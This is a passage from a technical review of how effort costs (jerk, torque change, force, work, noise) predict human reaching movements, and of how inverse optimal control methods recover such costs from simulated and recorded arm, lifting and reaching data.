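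These costs predict different movements for a single mass m pushed along a line by a force F without friction or gravity. Minimizing squared force requires the fourth derivative of position to be zero, so position is a cubic function of time. For absolute work, accelerating the mass to its peak speed v takes ½mv², and braking it takes the same again. The total, mv², is lowest when the peak speed equals the mean speed. The mass would have to reach that speed instantly, coast, and stop instantly, which a real arm can only approximate.

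| Cost | Formula | Best speed curve | Peak ÷ mean speed | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared jerk | ∫ (d³x/dt³)² dt | Bell | 1.875 | 720 D²/T⁵ |
| Squared force change | ∫ (dF/dt)² dt | The same bell | 1.875 | 720 m²D²/T⁵ |
| Squared force | ∫ F² dt | Parabola | 1.5 | 12 m²D²/T³ |
| Absolute work | ∫ \|F · dx/dt\| dt | Flat | 1 | m D²/T² |

Minimizing jerk and minimizing force change give exactly the same best movement, because the rate of change of force is mass times jerk. For that movement, doubling the mass quadruples the total squared force change but leaves the total squared jerk unchanged. For any cost in the table, mass does not affect the best movement of a given duration, so film of such a reach would not reveal the load.

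The duration of a movement might show whether the mover minimises force change or jerk. If the mover also penalises time, minimising force change makes the duration proportional to the cube root of the mass, so a movement takes 26% longer when the mass doubles. Minimising jerk gives the same duration for any load.

### Smoothness from noise

In 1998 Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed an explanation of smooth movement that doesn't involve effort. Muscles do not carry out commands exactly, and the error grows with the size of the command. Harris and Wolpert suggested that people choose the movement that makes the final position of the hand or eye least variable.

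In the simplest version, a command uᵢ at step i picks up a random error with variance k · uᵢ². If a unit of force at that step shifts the final position by wᵢ, then

variance of the final position = k · Σ wᵢ² · uᵢ²

Jerky movements need large commands, whose noise causes large errors, so the best movement is smooth. According to *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning*, if the noise doesn't grow with the command, the best movement is instead full acceleration followed by full braking, which is not how people move.

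The right-hand side of the formula is a weighted sum of squared commands, the same form as an effort cost. Avoiding noise can therefore look like saving effort, as it did for the moving hand in the previous section.

For the single mass, load cancels out of the formula. A heavier hand needs a proportionally larger command, which adds proportionally more noise, but that noise moves the hand proportionally less. In Harris and Wolpert's simulations of an arm with muscles, halving or doubling the inertia barely altered the speed curve. Minimum variance can therefore be as insensitive to load as minimum jerk, though for a different reason.

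Its distinctive prediction is that people slow down for small targets, because they choose the shortest duration that is accurate enough for the task. People do slow down, following Fitts's law, in which duration grows with the logarithm of the ratio of distance to target width. None of the costs in the table depends on target width. The slowing is good evidence that accuracy affects movement, but it doesn't rule out a penalty on effort as well, because a person could weigh both.

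Co-contraction, the tensing of opposing muscles, also counts against the simplest form of the noise account. Under that account it should only harm accuracy, because it adds noise without adding movement. Yet Berret and colleagues cite an experiment in which people co-contracted more when a pointing task with a fixed duration demanded more accuracy. They probably did so because a stiff joint resists disturbances, and the simple model doesn't include stiffness.

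### Why ordinary reaches hardly separate the costs

In the usual experiment, a seated person moves a hand between two points on a table. Berret and colleagues judge that minimum jerk, minimum torque change and minimum variance all predict this movement acceptably.

Most of the agreement comes from the task. The experimenter sets the start, the end and often the duration, and the hand must be at rest at both ends. Any cost that penalizes abrupt changes then produces a speed curve with a single hump. In the 30 cm reach, the minimum-jerk hand and the minimum-squared-force hand are never more than 1.6 cm apart at the same moment, although one speed curve is a bell and the other a parabola. A person's variation between attempts can easily hide this difference. Minimizing absolute work produces a larger gap, up to 4.4 cm, and a flat speed curve that matches human movement poorly.

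The table also supports the arm against gravity, which removes another source of disagreement. Uno and colleagues add that torque is locally proportional to acceleration when the arm is at rest, so torque change and jerk are closely related. For movements over moderate distances in front of the body, their two-joint model gave nearly the same results as minimum jerk.

### Movements that pull the predictions apart

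Uno and colleagues then looked for tasks for which the two models predict different movements. In one, the hand had to pass through a specified point on its way to the target. They placed this via-point either on the far side of the straight line from start to target or an equal distance on the near side. The two routes are mirror images, so minimum jerk predicts identical speed curves for them. Minimum torque change predicts one speed peak for the far route and two for the near one, and people's movements showed that difference.

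Another task began with the arm stretched out to the side and ended in front of the body. Minimum jerk always predicts a straight path, but almost all the paths of 16 people curved gently in the direction that minimum torque change predicts. In a third task, a spring pulled on the hand with a force that varied between about 3 and 10 newtons along the path predicted by minimum torque change. After practice, people settled on a curved path close to that prediction.

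These results are strong evidence against hand jerk as a general law, because no choice of arm measurements can make that model predict asymmetry or curvature. They support torque change less strongly, because its predictions depend on those measurements. Nakano, Imamizu and colleagues (1999) reported in *Quantitative Examinations of Internal Representations for Arm Trajectory Planning* that the 1989 paper had used too large an inertia and too small a viscosity, the resistance that grows with joint speed. Correcting either value alone gave unrealistic paths, because the two errors had offset each other.

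Muramatsu, Kagawa and Ogihara (2026), in *Effect of changes in the arm physical parameters*, measured how sensitive the model is to the arm's physical properties. They recomputed five of the original reaches, changing one property at a time, and recorded the area between each path and a straight line. Doubling the upper arm's mass changed that area by 2.8% on average, but doubling the forearm's mass changed it by 60.6%. When they replaced all the original values with realistic ones, the paths no longer resembled the roughly straight originals at any viscosity they tried. People's forearms differ in mass, but their paths don't differ nearly this much, though a doubling is well outside the normal range.

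In their calculations at high viscosity, two search methods sometimes found visibly different paths with almost the same total torque change. If such different paths have nearly the same cost, we can infer little about the cost from a person's choice between them.

Nakano and colleagues preferred a revised model, *minimum commanded torque change*. It uses the same formula, but the torque includes what the muscles need to overcome their own viscosity. They recorded 400 reaches per person, in a horizontal plane and in a vertical plane through the shoulder, and compared four models. The revised model best matched people's curvature, position, velocity, acceleration and torque. Minimum jerk of the joint angles, another purely kinematic cost, predicted curvature better than minimum jerk of the hand. Some of the apparent evidence for force-based costs may therefore be evidence that people plan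 in terms of joints.

Duration gives a cleaner test, because both kinds of minimum jerk predict the same path at any speed. Minimum torque change does too when there is no viscosity or gravity, because halving a movement's speed divides every torque by four and leaves their proportions unchanged. Viscous torque only halves, so it makes up a larger share of the total in slow movements and can bend the predicted path. Nakano and colleagues confirmed the revised model's prediction that slower reaches are more curved.

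Experiments that altered the forces on the arm have given mixed results. Nakano and colleagues list four from the 1990s that supported planning in terms of motion alone, and several others, including the spring experiment, that supported planning in terms of forces. They attribute the conflicting results to differences in how much practice people had and how strongly the altered forces affected the best path.

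#### Lifting and lowering

Gravity separates the costs in a different way. Suppose the single mass goes straight up by a distance D. The squared jerk is the same as on the table. The total squared force becomes

12m²D²/T³ + m²g²T

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the new term is the cost of supporting the weight for T seconds. Slower is no longer always better. The best duration is √(6D/g), or 0.43 seconds for a 30 cm lift, without any separate price on time. Absolute work gives yet another answer. As long as the lift is gentle enough that the hand never has to push the mass downwards, the work is mgD however long it takes, so a mover who minimised work would have no preference between a brisk lift and a slow one.

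The shape of the path may be less informative than the timing. Nakano and colleagues compared horizontal and vertical reaches with the same shoulder and elbow rotations and found almost the same curvature in both planes. In simulations by Uno and colleagues, a load of several hundred grams only slightly changed the predicted path of a large vertical reach.

#### Letting the person choose where to finish

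Where a person chooses to end a reach could reveal which cost they minimise, but specifying the end point removes that choice. Berret and colleagues therefore asked people to touch a tall vertical bar wherever they liked. Squared jerk of the hand is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical term, so the path to the bar that minimises it is always a level, straight line, whatever the load. Costs that involve torque or work depend on the arm's posture and weight, and can be lowest for a reach that ends higher or lower. When Berret and colleagues simulated reaches from the same starting positions to points and to bars, the predictions of minimum jerk and minimum torque change differed much more for the bars.

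In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement from the optimal control viewpoint*, Vu, Isableu and Berret (2016) replaced the bar with a horizontal surface. Ten people pointed to any spot on it at three speeds, with and without a weight on the forearm. They touched closer to the body when they moved faster or carried the weight. At normal speed, an index of how far forward they touched fell from 74.2% to 72.0% with the weight on. The weight did not detectably change the curvature of their paths or the duration of the movement, which averaged 0.49 seconds without the weight and 0.52 with it.

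An observer could infer the load from the end point people chose, but not from the curvature of their path. But the shift in end point was small compared with the differences between people, so detecting it would take many recordings of the same person. The steady duration is weak evidence against a penalty on force, because Vu and colleagues had told people how fast to move. They needed a mixture of kinematic, energetic and torque-based costs to reproduce the whole pattern.

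### When jerk can stand in for an action cost

Squared jerk is a fair proxy for squared torque change when the same person moves the same load for the same duration, over moderate distances in front of the body, with external support for the arm's weight. Torque is then nearly proportional to acceleration, so the smoother of two reaches usually has less torque change too. Determining whether it also uses less energy requires oxygen measurements, which a later section covers.

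Jerk is harder to measure than to predict because the recorded positions must be differentiated three times, once more than for torque. If a camera records position 100 times a second with independent errors of 1 mm, those errors alone produce an apparent jerk of about 4,500 m/s³, whereas the true peak in the 30 cm reach is 66 m/s³. Analysts therefore smooth the recording first, so the measured smoothness of the movement depends partly on how much smoothing they apply.

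Comparing effort across different loads by jerk is a mistake even with perfect recordings, because jerk leaves out a factor of mass squared. Springs and other outside forces cause a similar error. Replacing jerk with torque change corrects for the load but still assigns no effort to a steady hold. A muscle-based measure can also miss effort. Katayama (2025), in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*, minimises the rate of change of muscle stress, but first divides each torque among the muscles by the usual convention of minimising squared stress, which leaves out any extra co-contraction.

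For slow lifts, jerk can rank movements in the wrong order. If a person takes 1.3 seconds to raise a box 30 cm instead of 0.65, the total squared jerk falls by 97%, while the total squared force rises by 89% because the arms support the box for twice as long. An observer who measured effort by jerk would conclude that the slower lift took less effort.

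## Tests in simulation, where the true cost is known

Nobody can directly observe a person's effort cost to check whether an inferred one is right. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, fitted a cost to a rhesus monkey's reaches, and the movements they simulated from it closely resembled the monkey's. But different costs can produce the same movement, so the resemblance doesn't show that they found the monkey's cost.

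In a simulation, the researcher chooses the cost. In a typical test, the researcher picks a set of weights for the cost terms and uses a model of the body to compute the best movement. The researcher then adds measurement errors, removes the actions, and tries to recover the weights from the noisy movement. Sometimes the recovered weights are wrong even though they produce the right movement. With a real person, the researcher would miss this mistake because they could compare only the movement.

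### Bilevel search

The nested-loop procedure described earlier is called *bilevel search*. The outer loop adjusts the weights until the movement that the inner loop computes resembles the recording. One measure of resemblance is the average squared difference in joint angles. Because the method compares whole movements, random errors in the recorded positions largely average out.

The search is slow because each new set of weights requires solving the entire movement again. Many versions of the outer loop also have no formula for which way to adjust the weights, so they have to try a large number. The search can also stop at weights that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall.

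### Checking the conditions for an optimum

A faster method, *inverse KKT*, avoids the inner loop. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which an optimum must satisfy. Their main idea is that the cost is level at an optimum, like the ground at the bottom of a valley, so no small permitted change to an optimal movement lowers the cost to first order. The slope of a weighted sum of costs is the weighted sum of their slopes, and the analyst can calculate each slope directly from the recording. The method then chooses the weights that bring the total slope closest to zero, which is an ordinary least-squares problem that a computer solves almost instantly.

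With a perfect recording and a complete list of candidate costs, the true weights satisfy the conditions exactly. A little noise can ruin the answer, because the slopes depend on high derivatives of position. Suppose a hand makes a 30 cm reach in 0.65 seconds, starting and ending at rest, and minimises

∫ ( ρ · v² + a² ) dt

where v is speed and a is acceleration. For a given mass, the second term is proportional to squared force, so ρ is the weight on speed relative to force. The best path satisfies x⁽⁴⁾ = ρ · x⁽²⁾ at every moment, where the raised numbers count derivatives. Inverse KKT computes both derivatives from the recording and picks the ρ that makes the two sides match most closely.

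Suppose a camera records the position 100 times a second. If it places the hand slightly too far forward in one frame, the second derivative there becomes strongly negative and the fourth strongly positive. These opposite signs are what a negative ρ would produce. The table gives the average estimate of ρ when the true value is 20, alongside the typical error from fitting the whole path, as bilevel search does.

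| Random error in each position | Average estimate from inverse KKT | Typical error from fitting the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| 0.001 mm | 17 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 mm | −300 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 mm | −17,000 | 0.2 |
| 1 mm | −33,000 | 2 |

With errors of 1 mm, inverse KKT would give almost the same estimate for every mover, because the estimate would depend on the camera's frame rate and hardly on the movement. If the analyst forbids negative weights, the estimate is zero for every mover. Smoothing the recording first would help, but, as with jerk, the amount of smoothing would affect the estimate.

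Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, cite tests on a two-joint arm in which errors of only 0.1° in the joint angles caused inverse KKT to produce badly wrong weights and movements. They add that researchers who used the method on human movement rarely recomputed the movement from the recovered weights, a step that could have exposed the problem.

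### Faster without the noise problem

The same paper describes a *single-level* method that avoids the inner loop in another way. It adjusts the weights and a clean, simulated movement together so that the movement is as close as possible to the recording while exactly satisfying the conditions for an optimum. The method uses the recording only to measure its distance from the clean movement, so it never differentiates the recording's errors.

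Bečanović and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that swings up from beside the body to a point in front of it in 1.2 seconds. The cost was a weighted sum of the squares of joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and torque change. An arm that minimises squared torque first swings backwards to gather speed from gravity, while one that minimises squared hand velocity moves the hand in a straight line. The observer knew the arm's masses and lengths, and each joint had a single motor, so the joint angles were enough to determine the torques.

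The researchers added random errors of 0.1° to 10° to each joint's angles and tried to recover the weights from one noisy reach. Only a few combinations of noise levels led to large errors in the weights. The average computing time was 0.55 seconds, compared with 8.24 seconds for bilevel search.

At some noise levels, the weights were wrong even though the movement matched well. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to candidate costs with similar effects, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the best movement, so the noise determines which mixture fits slightly better. They suggest using more than one reach to prevent this.

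A movement can satisfy the method's conditions for an optimum without being the best one, just as the ground is level at the top of a hill as well as at the bottom of a valley. This didn't cause errors in the simulations, but it could with a more complicated body. The method also leaves out limits on strength and joint range, so it does not apply to someone lifting as hard as they can.

### Could any weights explain the movement?

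All these methods return the best weights for a given list of candidate costs, even if the true cost is not on the list. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, propose a way to test the list. They measure the distance from the recorded movement to the nearest movement that is optimal for some choice of weights. If the distance is much larger than the measurement error, no weights can explain the movement and the list needs changing.

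Suppose a person may touch a vertical bar at any height, and the analyst has two candidate costs, both quadratic in the height of the touch. One is lowest at 100 cm and the other at 120 cm. Any mixture of the two is lowest somewhere from 100 to 120 cm, so a touch at 130 cm is at least 10 cm from what any mixture predicts. If the two costs are equally steep, equal weights fit a touch at 110 cm exactly, but that doesn't show that the candidate costs are right. The person may have chosen that height for a reason the analyst never considered.

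Finding the nearest optimal movement is difficult. A search may stop too early and overstate the distance, making a good list look bad. For quadratic costs, the researchers therefore also compute a lower bound on the true distance. If this bound is large, the analyst can safely reject the list.

### What the variation between attempts adds

A person never repeats a reach in exactly the same way. These differences contain information about effort if muscle noise grows with the size of the command, but the methods above treat them as errors to average out.

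Suppose a hand is a distance x from its target and has one chance to correct its position. A command u moves it by u · (1 + cε), where ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The number c is therefore the size of the noise relative to the command. If the mover pays for the squared distance that remains and for effort r · u², the expected cost is

(x − u)² + c² · u² + r · u²

and the best command is u = x / (1 + c² + r).

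From the average correction alone, the observer can infer only the sum c² + r. The scatter around that average has size c · u, so the observer can divide it by the average correction to get c, and then calculate r. If c is 0.5 and r is 0.05, the mover corrects 77% of the error on average. An observer who ignored the noise would infer that r is 0.30, six times its true value.

Scatter doesn't reveal the strength of the actuator, because a stronger actuator magnifies the movement and its scatter equally. But it might reveal co-contraction. If two opposing muscles have independent noise of this kind, the variance of their net pull is c² · (u₁² + u₂²), which is c² times the effort cost. The activations (3, 0) and (5, 2) from the earlier example produce the same average pull, but the standard deviation of the pull is 1.8 times as large for (5, 2). This would be harder to use on a real arm, because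 co-contraction also stiffens the joint, which reduces how far the noise moves it.

### Averaging over hidden commands and beliefs

Schultheis and colleagues' algorithm uses variation of this kind throughout a movement. Their simulated mover senses the state of its hand imperfectly. It combines what it senses with what it expected to form a belief about that state, and chooses each command based on that belief. The experimenter knows how the body and the noise work, but observes only the trajectory.

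For each proposed cost, the algorithm computes how a mover with that cost would update its belief and choose its commands. It then steps through the recording, keeping a probability distribution over what the mover might believe. At each step, it predicts the next state by averaging over the possible beliefs and the commands that would follow from them. It calculates how probable the recorded next state was, then uses that state to update the distribution. The product of these probabilities is the *likelihood* of the whole recording, and the algorithm searches for the cost that maximizes it.

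Schultheis and colleagues tested this kind of inference on simulated reaches with one joint. The cost function penalized missing the target, still moving or pushing at the end, and the size of the commands throughout. With 100 reaches, the typical error in the logarithm of the control-cost weight was 0.024, or a few per cent of the weight. Each tenfold increase in the number of reaches reduced the errors in the weights by a factor of about six.

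When the experimenter could observe only the hand's position, not its speed or force, the error in the control-cost weight rose to just 0.040. The weights on final speed and final force had larger errors, 0.11 and 0.26, but they still produced movements close to the originals. The method also recovered the control cost accurately in a model of eye movements, apart from a few outliers, and in 2,000 randomly generated problems with two separate control costs.

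Matching both the average movement and its variability is not always enough to recover the true costs. Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, used a bilevel search to recover the costs and noise levels together. The search used the positions and velocities of a simulated hand moving in a plane, but not the commands. When the noise grew with the command, the fit accounted for at least 96% of the variation over time in every average and variance. Yet the weights on control effort were wrong by 41%, and one of the weights on final speed was almost five times its true value.

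This is probably because many mixtures of the eight weights lead to nearly the same averages and variances. A poor estimate of the muscle noise can't explain it, because the search recovered the noise to within 3%. Karg and colleagues also fitted the variance at each moment separately, which ignores how a deviation at one moment affects the correction at the next. The likelihood method uses that information, but it was also tested on an easier problem, with three unknown weights and known noise.

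Real arms are harder to model than a single joint because the effect of a torque depends on the arm's posture. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, extended the likelihood method to such bodies by replacing their equations with linear approximations around the recorded movement. They tested 100 random combinations of control cost, final-speed cost, muscle noise and sensory noise on a two-joint arm, with 50 simulated reaches for each. The median error was 11%, compared with 93% for a standard method that estimates the torques from the motion and then treats those estimates as measurements. The standard method did worse partly because it doesn't model the mover's imperfect senses.

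The extended method was less accurate on some other tasks. Its median error was 12% for swinging a pendulum, 31% for walking to a target and 41% for balancing a pole on a cart, though the comparison method had errors of roughly 200% or more on all three. Straub and colleagues warn that the method probably won't work with many unknown parameters, because the search may get stuck or several combinations may fit equally well.

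### Correcting for known measurement noise

An analyst who knows how large the measurement errors are can subtract their effect. For example, random errors with variance s² raise the average squared measurement by s². Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, correct averages of this kind before fitting the cost. The fitting problem then has no false optima where a search could get stuck. They prove that, with enough data and fine enough approximations, the demonstrator's behaviour comes arbitrarily close to optimal under the fitted cost. This does not guarantee that the fitted cost is the only one possible.

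Their simplest test used 100 random costs for a mover with a position, a velocity and one action. It used 256 short trajectories for each cost, with errors of 0.05 in every measurement. When each set of weights was scaled to length 1, the estimated weights on position and velocity were typically off by about 0.01, and these two weights determine the weight on the action.

However, the method requires recordings of the actions as well as the states. In this test, an observer who had only the states could estimate each action from the change in velocity, but with an error of about 0.7, when the actions range from −1 to 1. That is fourteen times the error in the recorded actions. The same kind of correction might still work, but it would need much more data.

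### When the observer has the wrong model

In most of these tests, the simulated mover follows the same model that the observer uses to interpret it. The observer's model has the correct body masses and noise law, and the true cost is among the candidates it considers. Success shows that an algorithm can recover the true cost under those conditions, but it is weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform on a real person, who will differ from the model in unanticipated ways.

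A few experiments give the observer a wrong model. Schultheis and colleagues repeated their reaching test with an observer whose model left out the fact that noise grows with the command. The average error in the logarithms of the weights rose from 0.027 to 1.766, so the typical weight was wrong by a factor of about six or more. Giving the observer constant noise of the correct average size reduced the error to 0.702, which is still at least a factor of two.

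Straub and colleagues tested what happens when the observer overlooks the mover's uncertainty. Their simulated mover had to reach a target in a room where it could judge its own position well only near a light. It went to the light before the target, although the detour took extra effort. Using a model that included the mover's uncertainty, the researchers correctly inferred that it had no preference for the light itself. The comparison method left out that uncertainty, which was the real reason for the detour, and so wrongly inferred a preference for being on that side of the room.

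The observer in all these tests knows the body's equations. A mistake in them can be impossible to detect from the fit. Take the earlier reach again, in which the mover seemed to dislike speed with a weight of ρ = 20. Suppose the mover actually minimises nothing but squared force, but has to overcome a drag on the hand that grows with speed, so that F = m · a + B · v. Then

∫ F² dt = m² · ∫ a² dt + B² · ∫ v² dt

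The product of acceleration and speed contributes nothing to the total cost because its integral is half the change in v², which is zero for a hand that starts and ends at rest. The cost is then the same as before, with ρ = B²/m². For a 2 kg hand, a drag of about 9 newtons for each metre per second gives ρ = 20.

An analyst who leaves drag out of the arm model will therefore conclude that the mover dislikes speed. That cost will fit reaches of every distance and duration perfectly, and the list of candidate costs will pass the projection test. Strapping a weight to the hand won't reveal the mistake either, because both explanations predict the same change, but adding drag would. If the hand moved through a fluid that added another 9 newtons of drag for each metre per second, ρ would quadruple for a mover that minimises force but only double for one that has no drag of its own and dislikes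 speed.

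## Costs fitted to recorded human movement

The true cost behind recorded human movement is unknown, so researchers can't check a fitted cost against it, but they can check whether different analyses of the same movements agree. Two groups have fitted costs to the 2011 bar-reaching experiment. One found that saving energy was a major part of the cost, and the other found that it hardly mattered.

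### Reaching to a bar

Berret and colleagues seated 20 people in front of a 2.5-metre vertical bar, placed at 85% of arm's length from the shoulder. Each person looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip, 20 times from each of five starting postures. The 2,000 reaches lasted about 0.7 seconds each. Two light sticks kept the wrist straight, so only the shoulder and elbow could bend. Participants could touch the bar anywhere, but from a given posture, most touched it at roughly the same height each time.

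Reaching to a bar separates the candidate costs better than reaching to a point because the person also chooses the height, which gives an extra equation for the weights. As in inverse KKT, a small change from the chosen height must leave the total cost almost unchanged. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of absolute work and squared joint acceleration, and touching the bar 1 cm higher would add 2 units of work and save 1 unit of squared acceleration. These changes cancel only if acceleration has twice the weight of work. The equation is imprecise in practice because, in the researchers' simulations, the cost stayed within 10% of its minimum over whole stretches of the bar.

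The researchers considered eight candidate costs. Three measured smoothness: the squared jerk of the hand, and the squared jerk and squared acceleration of the joint angles. Three were mechanical: squared torque, torque change and absolute work. The last two were "neural effort", which is the size of the commands to the muscles, and a "geodesic" cost, which favours paths that need little kinetic energy. For each person, a bilevel search then found the single set of weights whose predicted paths best matched that person's average paths from all five postures. The fitting error, which combines the distance between the predicted and measured paths with the difference in their curvature, averaged 3.6 cm.

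Absolute work made up about 40% of the fitted cost and joint smoothness about 35%. Torque change and neural effort contributed almost nothing. For 15 of the 20 people, the fitted cost was essentially a mixture of absolute work and joint acceleration.

These percentages are contributions to the total cost, which are different from weights. If Cᵢ is the amount of cost i in the best movement and wᵢ is its weight, then

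contribution of cost i = wᵢ · Cᵢ / (sum of w · C over all the costs)

The weight on work was about ten times the weight on joint acceleration, yet the two contributed similar amounts because squared acceleration was numerically much larger. Weights also depend on the units. Measuring angles in degrees instead of radians multiplies squared acceleration by about 3,300, so its weight would have to fall by the same factor to describe the same person, and the contributions would stay the same.

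A large contribution doesn't prove that a cost shapes the movement, because adding a constant to the cost would raise its contribution without changing which movement is best. A better test is to remove the cost and refit the others. When Berret and colleagues fitted only the two postures from which people's paths bowed slightly upwards, they could not reproduce the bow without including work as a cost. This is stronger evidence for an energy cost than the 40% contribution.

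It has a weakness, however, because a mixture of two costs that err in opposite directions can match someone who minimises neither, as in the earlier example of costs lowest at 100 and 120 cm. From those two postures, minimising joint acceleration alone makes the path bow downwards, while minimising work alone makes it bow upwards too much. Still, with a single ratio of weights for all 20 people, the mixture matched their paths better than any one cost. But joint acceleration alone better predicted where they touched the bar, with an average error of about 5 cm compared with 8 cm for the mixture.

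Two participants behaved unusually. One touched the bar all over, and the other started to do so halfway through the experiment. In both cases the fitted cost contained no work term. This makes sense because, as the researchers point out, touching the bar at arbitrary heights wastes energy. It also suggests that the method doesn't find an energy cost in everyone. But the search fitted each person's average path, and the average of reaches to scattered heights may be a path that the person never intended. Perhaps these two were bored or curious, and the candidate costs included neither motive. Their fitting errors were high, at 6.1 and 6.2 cm, but the error alone would not have identified them, because the largest error, 6.5 cm, belonged to someone whose behaviour the researchers did not describe as unusual.

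### The same reaches, fitted again

Mehrdad and colleagues used recordings of 15 people from this experiment and let the weights change during the movement. They cut each reach into two-sample windows and gave every window its own seven weights. At 100 samples a second, a reach of 0.7 seconds has 35 windows and therefore 245 weights, more than the 140 joint angles in the recording.

When the weights were fitted separately for each person and posture, the typical error in the joint angles was 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 degrees with the weights from the 2011 study. Joint acceleration contributed by far the most to the cost, and its weight was highest at the beginning and end of the reach. Torque change contributed a little in the middle. Energy, measured as absolute work, contributed little throughout.

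| | Berret and colleagues | Mehrdad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 15 |
| Candidate costs | 8 | 7 |
| Weights per person | 8 | About 1,225 (245 for each posture) |
| What the fit tries to match | Path of the hand | Joint angles and velocities at each moment |
| Largest contributions | Absolute work, joint smoothness | Joint acceleration |

The researchers also tried one cost for each person across all five postures, and then one cost for everyone. They report an average error of 11.2 degrees for the cost shared by everyone, 28% better than the 2011 weights. However, their figures for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, which makes the improvement about 20%. The summary row seems to have been copied by mistake, since its three numbers also appear as the results for one posture in a different fit.

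By the same calculation, the personal costs also had an average error of 12.5 degrees, so fitting each person separately was no more accurate than using the universal cost. The error fell to 9.6 degrees only when the weights could vary by posture as well as by person. If the weights measured how much a person dislikes effort, we would expect them to differ between people but stay fairly steady across postures.

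### Why the answers differ

Mehrdad and colleagues left hand jerk, joint jerk and neural effort out of their list of candidate costs, and added the squared velocities of the hand and joints. Both lists contain work and joint acceleration, so the choice of candidates probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. The definition of work may matter more, because the newer formula lets work at one joint cancel work at another, which makes the total look smaller in some reaches.

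Mehrdad and colleagues blame the scaling of the weights. They say the 2011 search restricted the relative sizes of the weights by fixing the one on joint acceleration at 1 and adjusting the others. In principle, this is a restriction only if the true weight on joint acceleration is zero, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best movement unchanged. Scaling could still have affected where the bilevel search stopped.

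The error measure is a more likely explanation. The 2011 fit compared the paths of the hand and ignored when the hand reached each point. Mehrdad and colleagues compared joint angles and velocities moment by moment, so errors in timing counted too. A joint that turns smoothly through 60 degrees in 0.7 seconds reaches a peak speed of about 160 degrees a second. A simulated movement that lags by 0.05 seconds is therefore off by 8 degrees at that moment, even if its path is perfect. Minimising work predicts the upward bow of the paths but, as the single-mass example showed, favours a flat speed curve that people don't produce, and a fit to paths doesn't detect that fault. Part of the 15.4-degree error therefore comes from timing, which the 2011 fit did not try to match.

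Mehrdad and colleagues also argue that with errors as large as 15 degrees, many mixtures would fit equally badly, so the importance of work may be impossible to establish. That is a fair criticism, but their own fit has a similar problem because it has so many weights. Suppose a single joint minimises

∫ w(t) · a² dt

where a is its acceleration and the weight w can change over time. The method that gave the minimum-jerk curve shows that w · a must follow a straight line in time. For any reach that speeds up and then slows down, we can therefore make the reach exactly optimal by choosing w. We take a straight line that crosses zero at the moment of peak speed and divide it by the acceleration. For a minimum-jerk reach, with s as the fraction of time elapsed, this gives

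w = 1 / ( s · (1 − s) )

up to a constant factor. The weight is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends. When 5% of the time has passed, it is about five times as high as at the midpoint.

Mehrdad and colleagues found this same rise at the beginning and end, and interpreted it as a strategy for starting smoothly and stopping precisely. But the rise would appear in any reach whose acceleration starts and ends near zero, whatever the person was minimising. For a joint with constant inertia and no gravity or friction, minimising torque change gives the minimum-jerk curve, just as minimising force change did for the single mass. We therefore can't tell from the movement of such a joint whether a person was minimising torque change or jerk.

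*Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study by the same group, tested how well such fits predict new reaches. The researchers fitted ten reaches that one participant made from each posture, dividing the movement into one, six or eight sections, each with its own seven weights. They then predicted that person's other ten reaches and a second participant's reaches. The table gives the average errors in degrees.

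| Sections | Reaches used in the fit | New reaches, same person | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The extra weights also reduced the errors on new reaches, so they captured something repeatable. Going from six sections to eight improved the prediction for the same person but slightly worsened it for the other, which may be an early sign of overfitting. The error was only 10.4 degrees even with fixed weights, so much of the improvement over the 2011 weights may come from fitting each posture separately and from trying to match the joint angles at all. One person is too few to be confident about this. Work again contributed little.

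Neither group varied these choices one at a time, so we can't say how much each one matters. Refitting the original eight costs with fixed weights, but to joint angles and velocities, would show whether the evidence for an energy cost depends on ignoring timing.

Weights also change in other reaching experiments. Oguz, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Explain Human Arm Reaching Control*, recorded 15 people reaching from nine starting postures to nine target areas (81 combinations). A mixture of costs explained the reaches better than any single cost, and the relative weights of motion-based and force-based costs depended on the starting and final postures. They conclude that the nervous system adjusts these weights, and they propose a measure of discomfort that would account for the adjustment. But if discomfort is itself a cost, a fit that omits it could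 produce changing weights even if the person's preferences stayed the same.

### Lifting, walking and standing up

Fits to heavier and more complicated movements use more costs and have larger errors. *Minimal Observations Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Predicting Human Box-Lifting Motions* (2025) fits time-varying weights on ten candidate costs to the movements of people lifting heavy boxes onto a table. One of the costs penalizes coming close to the table, to represent the lifter's fear of hitting it. The average error across all joint angles was 11.5 degrees. According to the fitted weights, lifters first keep the torques in their legs low, then move the body and box smoothly, and finally avoid the table.

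The early emphasis on leg torque is plausible for a heavy load, and leg torque is the kind of action cost an observer would want to find. The late emphasis on the table is less informative because the box only comes near the table at the end of the lift. The researchers tried many settings of the algorithm and kept the best, so the 11.5-degree figure may be optimistic for lifts they did not use to choose the settings.

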